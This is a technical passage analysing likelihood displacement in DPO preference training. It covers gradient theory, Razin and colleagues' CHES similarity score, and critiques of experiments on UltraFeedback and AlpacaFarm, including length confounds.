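If the responses differ only at their last token, no later tokens can lose probability. Yuan and colleagues cover this case in Corollary 2, for a model in which DPO trains only the final layer and leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. They assume that earlier fine-tuning has left the model assigning equal probability to several tokens. The gradients of the two last tokens then have a negative inner product, and DPO raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected token's.

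The corollary covers only the last token. All positions share the final layer, so a training step that changes the last token's probability also affects the prefix. The analysis with separate scores for each position leaves out this effect. Yuan and colleagues show that if the effect is large enough, the probabilities of the two responses rise or fall together, and they expect this to be more likely with a long prefix. Their result does not determine whether both rise or both fall.

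A calculation for one prefix token suggests that the side effect is usually small. If the token is neither the chosen nor the rejected word, the effect depends on the difference between the probabilities the model gave those two words at that position, and both are often close to zero. The exception is a prefix that contains the rejected word, because lowering that word's probability at the end of the response also tends to lower it earlier, where the word was correct, unless the model already gave it a probability close to one there.

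The same analysis implies that the probability of a one-token chosen response should always rise, but in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments, the chosen token's probability fell. The most likely explanation is that DPO normally changes the hidden embeddings as well as the final layer. The responses in these experiments had no shared suffix, so shared tokens cannot explain every fall in chosen-response probability.

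### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues designed their GPT-2 experiment on the sentiment of tweets to test this analysis. It used GPT-2 small, already an old and very small model in 2024. The chosen response named the right sentiment, positive or negative, and the rejected response named the opposite one. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on four versions of the dataset that differed only in the words around the label. For a positive tweet, the chosen responses were:

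| Format | Chosen response | Words after the label | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | 0 | rises |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | 1 | falls |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | 5 | falls further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | 5 | does not rise |

The theorem predicts this order. The cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients followed the same order. It soon became negative for the single token and stayed negative, while it was positive for the short suffix and higher for the long one.

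For one pair in the last format, Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine similarity. Identical tokens had much higher similarities, some close to 1. The similarity is necessarily 1 for the words "It has a", because their contexts are the same in both responses and so their gradients are too. The high similarities after the label are more informative, because the gradients there largely agree even though the contexts differ.

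This is a cleaner test than comparing different datasets, because the task and the label stay the same while the amount of shared text changes. It supports the claim that a shared suffix can make the chosen response's probability fall instead of rise, but it is weaker support for the theorem's explanation. Under the theorem, one suffix token can lose at most 0.5 in a step, and only if the model gives it a very low probability after the chosen label. A model that has just learned to write "Positive sentiment" should give the second word a probability near 1. There is also no obvious reason for "based on my judgement" to be much more likely after the right label than after the wrong one. Yet adding a single word made the chosen response's probability fall, in runs where the measured gradients satisfied the first-order condition for a rise. Fine-tuning may have already made the label so likely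 that its probability could rise little further, in which case even small losses on other tokens would lower the probability of the whole response.

### Near-identical records

The same kind of pair occurs when newer models are trained to extract structured data. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to turn texts into records in JSON, a format full of brackets, field names and quotation marks. The chosen response was the correct set of records. The rejected response was a copy with one plausible error, such as a wrong label, a wrong link between records, a missing record or an extra one. Fodeh and colleagues argue that DPO on such pairs can widen the margin while lowering the probability of correct but uncertain tokens, which they call preferred-token erosion.

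This is consistent with the theorem, in which the correct label at the point of difference always gains, if the error comes early in the output. All the later records, including their labels, are then in the shared suffix, where tokens can lose probability. The formula for the suffix also shows which of these tokens can lose the most. In a two-token vocabulary, a closing bracket with a probability of 0.999 after the correct label and 0.99 after the wrong one would lose about 0.00002, roughly 1/2,000 of the loss in the earlier example. A later label can lose much more if the model is unsure of it and it depends on the earlier label.

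Fodeh and colleagues tested DPO on these pairs using PV-Miner, a set of clinical messages. They scored the main labels by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels found. Compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, DPO lowered the score in four of the six models, with changes ranging from −5.1 to +3.4 points out of 100. DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO in every model, but by at most 1.5 points. Fodeh and colleagues' own method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT term only for tokens in the chosen response whose probability is below a threshold. It raised the score in all six models, by 1.3 to 6.6 points. These scores measure the finished output rather than log-probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence of erosion. They suggest that protecting the whole response helps less than protecting its uncertain tokens.

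### Shared words in different contexts

Dutulescu and colleagues apply a similar idea to ordinary preference pairs. Before training, they compare the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the chosen response and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. The more a rejected token's gradient overlaps with either, the less DPO penalizes that token. On Olmo-3-7B, with about 209,000 pairs, this raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 41.02 to 41.99. When they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, which weakens the pull towards the reference model, DPO lost almost all its performance, while the weighted version reached 47.82.

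Part of this could come from penalizing the rejected response less, since the weights lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, whereas DPO gives every token a weight of 1. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this with random weights and with uniform weights of the same average size. Both did worse, so it evidently matters which tokens get the lighter penalty.

They also explain why matching words is a poor way to find those tokens. An earlier method, AAO, gives a token less weight if the other response contains a close match. It finds matches by comparing the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and these vectors are the same in every context. In one of their examples, the rejected response contains a wrong "2" in a calculation, and the chosen response has a correct "2" elsewhere. AAO would treat the wrong "2" as shared content and give it less weight, although it is the token that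 makes the response worse.

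## Similar internal representations and the CHES score

A language model's internal vectors reflect context that a comparison of words misses. Razin and colleagues used these vectors to work out when DPO lowers the probability of a chosen response, and derived a similarity score from the result.

### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

To predict the next token, a language model first uses a neural network to compute a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, from the prompt and the response so far. It then scores each token $z$ in the vocabulary by the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$, where the vector $W_z$ is the token's unembedding. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Of these two vectors, only $h$ depends on the context.

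In a real model, training changes $h$ only indirectly, through the network's weights. Razin and colleagues simplify this by treating the hidden embedding of every text as parameters that training can adjust directly. Theorists call this the unconstrained features model and have used it to study other aspects of deep learning. The analysis also assumes very small training steps, so its results are rates of change at one moment.

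### What pushes a one-token response down

Take a single prompt whose chosen and rejected responses are one token each, with current probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. DPO widens the gap between their scores in two ways. (The amounts below leave out the positive factor $C$.)

A gradient step can change the unembeddings by adding $h$ to the chosen token's and subtracting it from the rejected token's. The chosen token's score then rises by $\lVert h\rVert^2$, the rejected token's falls by the same amount, and no other score changes.

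The other way is to move the hidden embedding by $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, towards the chosen token's unembedding and away from the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token $z$ by $\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$.

A token's log-probability rises by the increase in its own score minus the average increase over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For the chosen token, this gives

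$$(1-p^++p^-)\lVert h\rVert^2+\big\langle W_{y^+}-\bar W,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle,\qquad \bar W=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,W_z$$

The part with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from the unembeddings and is never negative. The rest comes from the hidden embedding, and it is negative if the move raises the average token's score more than the chosen token's. Multiplied out, as in Razin and colleagues' Theorem 4, the expression has two terms that can push the chosen token down:

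$$-(1-p^++p^-)\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle\;-\sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

The left-hand term grows as the chosen and rejected unembeddings become more aligned, and Razin and colleagues present it as a formal version of the similarity claim. The sum on the right covers all other tokens. Probability shifts from the chosen token to those whose unembeddings point in the direction of the move.

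The link to similarity holds only if everything else stays fixed. If the chosen and rejected tokens had identical unembeddings, the hidden embedding would not move, and the chosen token's probability would rise or stay level. That probability can fall only if the unembeddings differ in a direction that favours some third token.

A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate of each unembedding stand for the strength of negation, with Never stronger than No, and let $h=(0,\,0.5)$. All three tokens then have a score of 1 and a probability of 1/3. Preferring No to Never moves the hidden embedding by $(1,2)-(2,2)=(-1,0)$, which is away from negation altogether:

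| Token | Unembedding | Effect of moving $h$ | Effect of changing unembeddings | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 2) | −1 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 2) | −2 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Yes | (−3, 2) | +3 | 0 | +3 |

DPO increases the margin by 1.5, as it is designed to, but No becomes less probable and Yes becomes more probable. The outcome depends on the size of $h$. With $h=(0,\,2)$, the change in the unembeddings would add 4 to the logit of No instead of 0.25, and No would become more probable.

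### Why frozen embeddings prevent the fall

Yuan and colleagues' analysis shows one-token chosen responses gaining probability, but Razin and colleagues found in experiments that such responses lost probability. The results differ because Yuan and colleagues analyzed training of only the final layer, which contains the unembeddings.

Yuan and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that the model divides its probability equally among $M$ tokens. The chosen and rejected gradients then have an inner product of $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, and each has a squared norm of $(M-1)\lVert h\rVert^2/M$. The chosen log-probability therefore rises by the squared norm minus the inner product, which is $\lVert h\rVert^2$. Razin and colleagues' Proposition 3 drops the assumption of equal probabilities. With $h$ frozen, only the $\lVert h\rVert^2$ part of the formula remains, and the chosen token rises at the rate $(1-p^++p^-)\lVert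 h\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. When the two probabilities are equal, this rate is $\lVert h\rVert^2$, as in Yuan and colleagues' theorem.

Once the hidden embedding can move, the chosen token may fall, though it need not, as Yuan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment showed.

Proposition 3 also bears on a rival explanation, the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that pushing down a rejected token in a model with fixed hidden embeddings moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely, and they suggested that this causes likelihood displacement. But Razin and colleagues point out that DPO also pushes the chosen token up, which always offsets the squeezing effect in this setting. The setting can therefore show what pushing down the rejected token does, but it cannot explain a fall in the probability of a one-token chosen response trained on its own. *Sharpness-Aware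 Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the setting, on the grounds that several effects found there also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

With more than one training pair, the chosen token's probability can fall even if the hidden embeddings are frozen, because all prompts share the same unembeddings. For example, one prompt might have Yes as its chosen token, while another has Sure as its chosen token and Maybe as its rejected one. Training on the second prompt also raises the score of Sure and lowers that of Maybe on the first, if the two prompts' hidden embeddings have a positive inner product. If Sure is already more probable than Maybe on the first prompt, Yes loses probability. In Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments, the inner products between prompts were all positive for all three models.

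### The one-token runs, step by step

The statements in those experiments concerned whether the ends justify the means. For statements endorsing that view, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", picked at random. For the rest, it taught the model to answer "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely". Each DPO run had 100 steps. Razin and colleagues discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, leaving five to ten runs per pair.

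The falls they report are the largest between any two steps of a run, so they need not begin at the start of training. The tokens that gained most since the start show a more complicated course. In the table, "variants" differ from a token only in capital letters or a leading space, and each figure is an average over the runs in which the token was among the top three gainers:

| Model | Pair | By step 5 | By step 25 | By step 100 |
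|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | Yes +0.87 | Yes +0.42, variants +0.49 | Yes +0.18, variants +0.73 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | Yes +0.40, No +0.27 (half the runs) | variants of No +0.99 | variants of No +0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | Yes +0.88 | Yes +0.93 | Yes +0.71, variants +0.22 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | No +0.82 | No +0.86 | No +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | Yes +0.53 | Yes +0.24 (7 of 10 runs), variants +0.34 | variants of Yes +0.97 |
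| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | Sure +0.79 (4 of 5 runs) | Sure +0.85 | Sure +0.86 |

In four of the six cases, the chosen token was more probable at the end of training than at the start. Its probability either fell from an earlier peak or dipped and then recovered. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the end of training with the start, so these four cases do not qualify. In the other two cases, Yes in Llama-3-8B and No in OLMo-1B, the chosen token's probability fell to nearly zero.

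When OLMo-1B was trained with DPO to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes rose only briefly. At step 5, Yes was among the tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs. By step 25, variants of No held nearly all the probability, and no form of Yes was in the top three. The gain lasted longer when Razin and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin. With IPO, the probability of Yes was up by 0.50 at step 25 in all ten runs, but a variant of No overtook it by step 100. The early phase may still matter in practice, because each pair in an ordinary dataset receives only one or a few updates of its own.

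The theory helps to explain why the chosen token often rises first and falls later. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 5 states that a token's gain depends on $\langle W_z,\,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones. Comparing this with the chosen token's score shows that another token $z$ gains on the chosen one whenever

$$\big\langle W_z-W_{y^+},\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle>\lVert h\rVert^2$$

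This condition does not involve the probability of $z$. A variant of Yes with a tiny initial probability can therefore grow faster than Yes for many steps before it has any visible effect. Meanwhile, the probability of Yes rises as the probabilities of No and other tokens fall. The probability of Yes starts to fall only once the variant's probability is large enough for its growth to reduce that of Yes.

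It is harder to explain why a token with the opposite meaning gains probability. Razin and colleagues split $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ into a part along the chosen unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for all six pairs. They argue that because directions in this space often carry meaning, the hidden embedding can move towards tokens that have little to do with the chosen one. But the size of the perpendicular part does not predict how much probability such tokens gain. For No and Never, it was about 20 times as large as the parallel part in Gemma-2B (3.14 against 0.16) and only 1.4 times as large in OLMo-1B (2.26 against 1.62). Yet the large gain for Yes occurred in OLMo-1B, while words of agreement featured in only a few Gemma-2B runs. Theorem 5 explains how this is possible, because the gain depends on whether the move points towards Yes in particular.

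### Longer responses

For responses of several tokens, the theorem adds up effects between every pair of positions. Let $h_k^+$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and let $r_k^+$ be its prediction error there. The prediction error is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. The entry for the token that actually comes next is one minus its probability, and every other entry is minus that token's probability. With the same notation for the rejected response, the change in the chosen log-probability includes

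$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k^+,h_{k'}^+\rangle\;-\;\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k^+,h_{k'}^-\rangle$$

$$\alpha^+_{k,k'}=\langle r_k^+,r_{k'}^+\rangle,\qquad \alpha^-_{k,k'}=\langle r_k^+,r_{k'}^-\rangle$$

The left-hand sum is the effect on the chosen response's probability of training the model to raise it, and the right-hand sum is the effect on that same probability of training the model to lower the rejected response's. The full formula also contains the unembedding terms from the one-token case, applied to the first token at which the responses differ, and some terms that are never negative.

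Both sums arise because all positions share the same unembeddings, so they remain even if the hidden embeddings are frozen. Proposition 3 therefore has no counterpart for long responses. In the example of a shared suffix, the model gave a token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the prediction errors are $(0.1,-0.1)$ and $(0.3,-0.3)$, so $\alpha^+$ is 0.02 and $\alpha^-$ is 0.06. This position contributes

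$$0.02\,\lVert h^+\rVert^2-0.06\,\langle h^+,h^-\rangle$$

The chosen response's probability falls if the inner product $\langle h^+,h^-\rangle$ is more than a third of $\lVert h^+\rVert^2$. The earlier analysis of shared tokens had to assume that some fraction of the rejected push carries over to the chosen context. Here that fraction is $\langle h^+,h^-\rangle/\lVert h^+\rVert^2$, which anyone with access to the model can measure.

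The coefficients lie between −2 and 2. Greater similarity between the two hidden embeddings pushes the chosen response's probability down if the coefficient $\alpha^-$ is positive and up if it is negative. Two positions with the same next token usually have a positive coefficient. So do two positions with different, unexpected tokens if the model expected the same third token at both, because the two prediction errors then both have a large negative entry for that third token. At the point where the responses diverge, the coefficient is often negative. For example, it is −0.5 if the model gives the chosen and rejected tokens a probability of 0.5 each.

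Razin and colleagues measured the coefficients for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preference datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. On average, over 69% were positive.

### The CHES score

Since most coefficients are positive, Razin and colleagues set them all to one. They also drop the unembedding terms and reverse the sign, so that a higher number means a steeper fall. Each double sum then becomes an inner product of two totals. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and $H^-$ for the sum of the rejected response's. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

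$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

Computing it takes one pass of each response through the model, with no gradients.

The simplification may give nearly a third of the coefficients the wrong sign, a share that Razin and colleagues acknowledge is not negligible. It also ignores the size of the coefficients. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, no entry of its prediction error exceeds 0.01 in size, so the true coefficients for that position are close to zero. The CHES score gives such a token the same weight as one with a low probability. Razin and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that the score predicted which pairs lose the most probability.

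Later work on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the coefficients. GRPO samples several answers to each question, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. It named this lazy likelihood displacement, which it defines to include any fall and any rise smaller than a small constant $\epsilon$. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves a theorem of the same form as Razin and colleagues' for models that use search tools. Similar embeddings again strengthen the downward push on correct answers. A low probability of the incorrect answers also strengthens it, by making their prediction errors larger, but the CHES score does not reflect this effect.

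*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares ordinary GRPO with training that ignores all incorrect answers. When incorrect answers were ignored, the model's confidence in the correct ones grew significantly more for most questions. This supports the idea that penalizing incorrect answers limits the growth of confidence in correct ones, but it does not show that similarity between the answers contributes to the effect.

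### What a high score means

Suppose that the chosen response's hidden embeddings add up to $(2,1)$, so that $\lVert H^+\rVert^2=5$. Three rejected responses with different sums give these scores:

| $H^-$ | $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle$ | CHES score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 7 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −2 |

The middle row includes the case of two identical responses, which score zero. A rejected response with a different sum can score higher. Razin and colleagues describe higher-scoring pairs as more similar, but this is not similarity in the everyday sense, because an exact copy would then have the highest possible score. A near-copy scores close to zero, and whether this is high or low for a dataset depends on the other pairs in it.

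The score is not symmetric either. Swapping the responses in the first row, so that $(3,1)$ is the chosen sum and $(2,1)$ the rejected one, changes the score from 2 to $7-10=-3$. The scores for the two orders of preference add up to $-\lVert H^+-H^-\rVert^2$, so if one is positive, the other must be negative.

This asymmetry follows from the gradient coupling. At first order, the chosen response's probability falls when $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is greater than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. The CHES score is positive when $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle$ is greater than $\lVert H^+\rVert^2$, which is the same condition with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. In both cases the two vectors must point in similar directions, and the rejected one must be longer. Because the CHES score leaves out some terms, its sign does not exactly predict whether the probability rises or falls. The score is more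 useful for ranking pairs.

### Length, and a score that corrects for it

The sum of a response's hidden embeddings tends to grow with its length because the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so they don't largely cancel out. Razin and colleagues found that for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive.

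As an extreme case, suppose that every inner product equals 1. If the chosen response has $n^+$ tokens and the rejected one has $n^-$, the CHES score is $n^+(n^--n^+)$. A 200-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one would score 40,000, and swapping the lengths would give −80,000, whatever the texts are about.

The most extreme pairs in UltraFeedback show this pattern. One of the ten pairs with the highest CHES scores for Llama-3-8B answers a word problem about the price of birdhouses. The chosen solution has 210 tokens and the rejected one has 425. The rejected solution sets up a string of unhelpful proportions and is not a near-copy of the chosen one. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs answers a request for a crab bisque recipe. The chosen response is a 508-token recipe, while the rejected one has 16 tokens and only restates the request and gives a confidence level.

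A filter that removed high-scoring pairs would therefore remove many whose rejected response is the longer one, and the remaining data could teach the model to prefer long answers. To avoid this when filtering data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalized score:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\langle H^+,H^-\rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|}-\frac{\lVert H^+\rVert^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

The length-normalized CHES score uses the average hidden embedding of each response instead of the sum. Suppose the chosen response has two tokens whose embeddings sum to $(2,1)$, and the rejected response has four tokens whose embeddings sum to $(4,2)$. The plain score is 5, but the normalized score is 0 because both averages are $(1,\,0.5)$. If all inner products between token embeddings equal 1, the normalized score is 0 for every pair of responses.

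The normalized score matches the theorem less closely, because the theorem uses sums rather than averages. According to the theorem, a long rejected response can lower the chosen response's probability more than a short one can, because it has more tokens. Normalizing removes this effect along with the unwanted preference for long responses.

### One moment, and no architecture

Razin and colleagues name two limits of their theory. It describes the change in log-probability at one moment in training rather than over a whole run, and it does not account for the architecture of the network that computes the hidden embeddings.

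The one-token runs show how much token probabilities can change after training begins. Training Llama-3-8B, without prior supervised fine-tuning, to prefer Sure to Yes raised the probability of Sure by 0.88 within five steps. By step 25, the token "certain" (with a leading space) had gained 0.93, and at some point the probability of Sure fell from 0.99 to nearly zero. By step 100, Sure was up by 0.99. If the relative rates of growth had kept their initial signs, "certain" could not have overtaken Sure and then fallen behind again.

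The theory leaves out the network's architecture, and this omission matters most after the two responses diverge. In the theory, every context has its own hidden embedding, so adjusting the embeddings at later positions of the chosen response can only help that response. In a real network, the same weights compute the hidden embeddings for both responses, so lowering the rejected response's probability also changes the embeddings along the chosen one. The theory includes the effects that one response has on the other through the shared unembeddings, but not through these shared weights, which make up most of the model.

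For long responses, the theory also does not predict which other responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 7 gives a formula for how the probability of any third response changes, which again uses inner products between hidden embeddings. But the signs of its coefficients are hard to assess in general, so similarity to the chosen or rejected response could raise or lower the third response's probability. A high CHES score indicates that the chosen response may lose probability, but not whether the responses that replace it are better or worse.

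## Which measure of similarity predicts the fall

The theory has limits, so the CHES score might not work on real preference data. In 2024, Razin and colleagues tested whether it identifies the pairs whose chosen responses lose the most probability, and compared it with two other measures.

### The percentile experiment

The data were a random sample of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 pairs in AlpacaFarm that people had labelled. Razin and colleagues dropped pairs with an empty response or a very long prompt, then ranked the rest from least to most similar in three ways:

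- by CHES score, using the hidden embeddings of the model they were about to train
- by normalized edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to the fall
- by the inner product of the two last hidden embeddings, the vectors that the model computes after reading each whole response

They chose the inner product as a natural candidate because they knew of no other property of a pair that earlier work had linked to the fall.

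From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs: the least similar, the most similar, and those centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model separately on each subset for one epoch and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. They averaged the results over three runs.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall, for every model. Chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the subsets with high scores and gained probability in those with low scores. When the subsets were grouped by either of the other two measures, chosen responses gained probability at almost every level of similarity, and the few falls were minor. Razin and colleagues report similar findings for DPO and IPO on AlpacaFarm, and for learning rates five times as high or half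 as high. The models were Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and, on AlpacaFarm, OLMo-1B.

Five subsets can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match that recurs across models is very unlikely to be chance. But these are averages over 512 pairs, so the highest-scoring subset could still contain many chosen responses that gained probability.

The runs were also short, each with only 16 updates on batches of 32 at a low learning rate. This is close to the situation the theory describes, in which the model has barely moved from its starting point. In the one-token experiments, the probability of a chosen response could rise early and fall later, and 16 updates may be too few to reveal such a reversal.

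### Why edit distance failed on ordinary data

These results seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, where more shared text between the responses made the chosen response's probability fall. If each word counts as one token, the normalized edit distance in that experiment was 1 for the single-token format, 0.5 for the short suffix and 0.17 for the long suffix, so it predicted the order of the outcomes well.

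Ordinary preference data contain few pairs whose responses share long stretches of text. UltraFeedback's responses usually come from different models that answered the same prompt independently, so even the most similar tenth of pairs may have few such stretches. Ranking the pairs by edit distance therefore mostly separates very different responses from somewhat less different ones. The shared-suffix mechanism requires both responses to continue with the same tokens in similar contexts, so it can have little effect when their wording differs throughout.

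Edit distance also depends on length. Turning a short text into a long one takes at least as many insertions as there are extra tokens, so two responses of very different lengths always count as dissimilar. The normalized distance is at least 0.51 for the birdhouse pair, which has a high CHES score, and at least 0.97 for the crab bisque pair, which has a low one. A ranking by edit distance would tend to put both kinds of pair towards the dissimilar end, where their opposite effects would partly cancel in the average.

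### Symmetric measures and a signed outcome

The comparison also disadvantages the two rival measures for a reason unrelated to how well they capture similarity. Both are symmetric, so they give a pair the same value whichever response is the chosen one. The CHES score and the outcome it predicts both depend on which response is chosen.

To first order, one training step changes the chosen log-probability by $C(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle)$. Swapping the labels would make this change $C(\lVert g^-\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle)$. The average of the two is

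$$\frac{C}{2}\,\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$$

which is never negative. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.95, the fall of $1.7C$ and the rise of $3.3C$ with the norms swapped average out to a rise of $0.8C$.

Among pairs with similar values on a symmetric measure, if the chosen response is as likely to have the larger gradient as the smaller one, the chosen log-probability is expected to rise, at least to first order. This holds at any level of similarity, though the expected rise is smaller for more similar pairs because their gradients are closer together. Razin and colleagues' results for edit distance and the last hidden embeddings roughly match this prediction, with rises at almost every level and a few minor falls.

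A symmetric measure could therefore fail this test even if it identifies the pairs in which the chosen response's probability can fall, because it does not predict in which of those pairs it will fall. A fair test would combine the measure with a measure of which response has the larger gradient, or check whether more similar pairs have both steeper falls and steeper rises for the same gain in margin.

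Another weakness of the inner product of the last hidden embeddings is that the model computes these vectors after the responses are complete, so it doesn't use them to predict any token in either response. The theorem behind the CHES score involves only the vectors the model does use for those predictions.

### The length objection

A more serious doubt about the CHES score itself is that in high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues' examples for Gemma-2B and OLMo-1B follow the same pattern as those for Llama-3-8B. A high-scoring pair for Gemma-2B has two tutorials on a messy fishtail braid, with 268 tokens in the chosen response and 564 in the rejected one. A low-scoring pair for OLMo-1B answers a request for an airplane seating chart, with 483 tokens in the chosen response and 93 in the rejected one.

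The experiment did not include difference in length as a baseline, so it does not show how much the hidden embeddings add beyond length. The length-only version of the score, $n^+(n^--n^+)$ for responses of $n^+$ and $n^-$ tokens, gives about 45,000 for the birdhouse pair and −250,000 for the crab bisque pair. This version needs no model, and it ranks the two pairs in the same order as the CHES score.

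An extreme example shows that length alone could produce the observed pattern. Suppose that every token in every response has the same gradient, with norm 1. A response of $n$ tokens then has a gradient of norm $n$, and a step on pair $j$ changes the chosen log-probability of pair $i$ by

$$C\,n_i^+\,(n_j^+-n_j^-)$$

Summed over a subset, these changes lower the probability of every chosen response if the subset's rejected responses have more tokens in total than its chosen responses, and raise it if they have fewer. Sorting by CHES score would then produce steep falls at one end and rises at the other, even though no pair is more alike in content than any other. Real gradients are far from identical, but some of this effect could remain where they tend to point in similar directions.

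The example also shows how pairs in a subset can affect one another. In a mixed dataset, pairs with a longer chosen response offset pairs with a longer rejected one. Sorting the data by CHES score separates the two kinds and removes this balance, so the falls may be steeper than the same pairs would cause in ordinary training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect called semantic spillover. When the training data included many pairs, gradients from one pair affected responses with related meanings in other pairs. The paper suggests that this may cause likelihood displacement.

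However, length has a real effect in Razin and colleagues' theorem, so a score that reflects length may predict the fall for the right reason. The experiment is good evidence that the CHES score predicts the fall, but much weaker evidence that the fall is worst when two responses are nearly alike. A pair can score highly because the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one.

### What a fair control would be

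The easiest control would be to rank the same pairs by $n^+(n^--n^+)$ and repeat the experiment. If this ranking predicted the fall as well as the CHES score does, the embeddings would add little to the prediction.

Researchers could also control for length by keeping only pairs whose responses differ in length by, say, less than 5%, and sorting those by CHES score. A sample of 5,000 pairs might leave too few for five subsets of 512, but the full UltraFeedback dataset has about 61,000. If the chosen-response probability still fell the most for the highest-scoring subset, a difference in length could not be the reason.

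Training on the same pairs with their labels swapped would separate the effect of similarity from that of asymmetry. The texts and their edit distance would stay the same, while the CHES score would change. The swapped labels would often be wrong, but that wouldn't matter for measuring changes in probability.

Razin and colleagues measured the change in the log-probability of the whole response, which tends to be larger for longer responses. Reporting the change per token as well would show whether the pattern depends on response length. They also trained on every subset for the same number of updates, 16. Near-identical pairs gain little margin per update, so the probabilities of their chosen responses may barely change in that time, even if they would fall a long way by the time the model had learned the preference. Comparing subsets after equal gains in margin would be a fairer test of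 edit distance.

### The length-normalized score

Razin and colleagues' experiment on unsafe prompts comes closest to removing the effect of length, because they ranked the preference pairs by the length-normalized CHES score. This version of the score seems to capture similarity in the everyday sense, since pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Likelihood displacement occurred both when they trained on the pairs of refusals alone and when they trained on the pairs of compliant responses alone.

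It also occurred in the pairs that the score marks as least similar. The table gives the average change in the chosen log-probability, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Training pairs | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
| 5% with the lowest normalized scores | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 |
| One refusal and one compliant response from other models | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 |

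The probability of chosen responses fell less in training on the lowest-scoring pairs, as the theory predicts, but these runs also involved much less training. There were about 370 training prompts, so the lowest 5% is only about 18 pairs. One epoch in batches of 32 gives about 12 updates on the full set but only one on the 18 pairs. The difference in how far the probability fell may therefore have little to do with similarity, and for Llama-3 it is also smaller than the standard deviation for the full set.

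The rises in the bottom row fit the similarity claim better, because each of those pairs contains a refusal and a compliant response. But the learning rate was a fifth of that in the other runs, and the responses came from a variety of other models. The models being trained may have initially assigned these unfamiliar responses lower probabilities, which would leave more room for a rise.

### Later work with CHES and other measures

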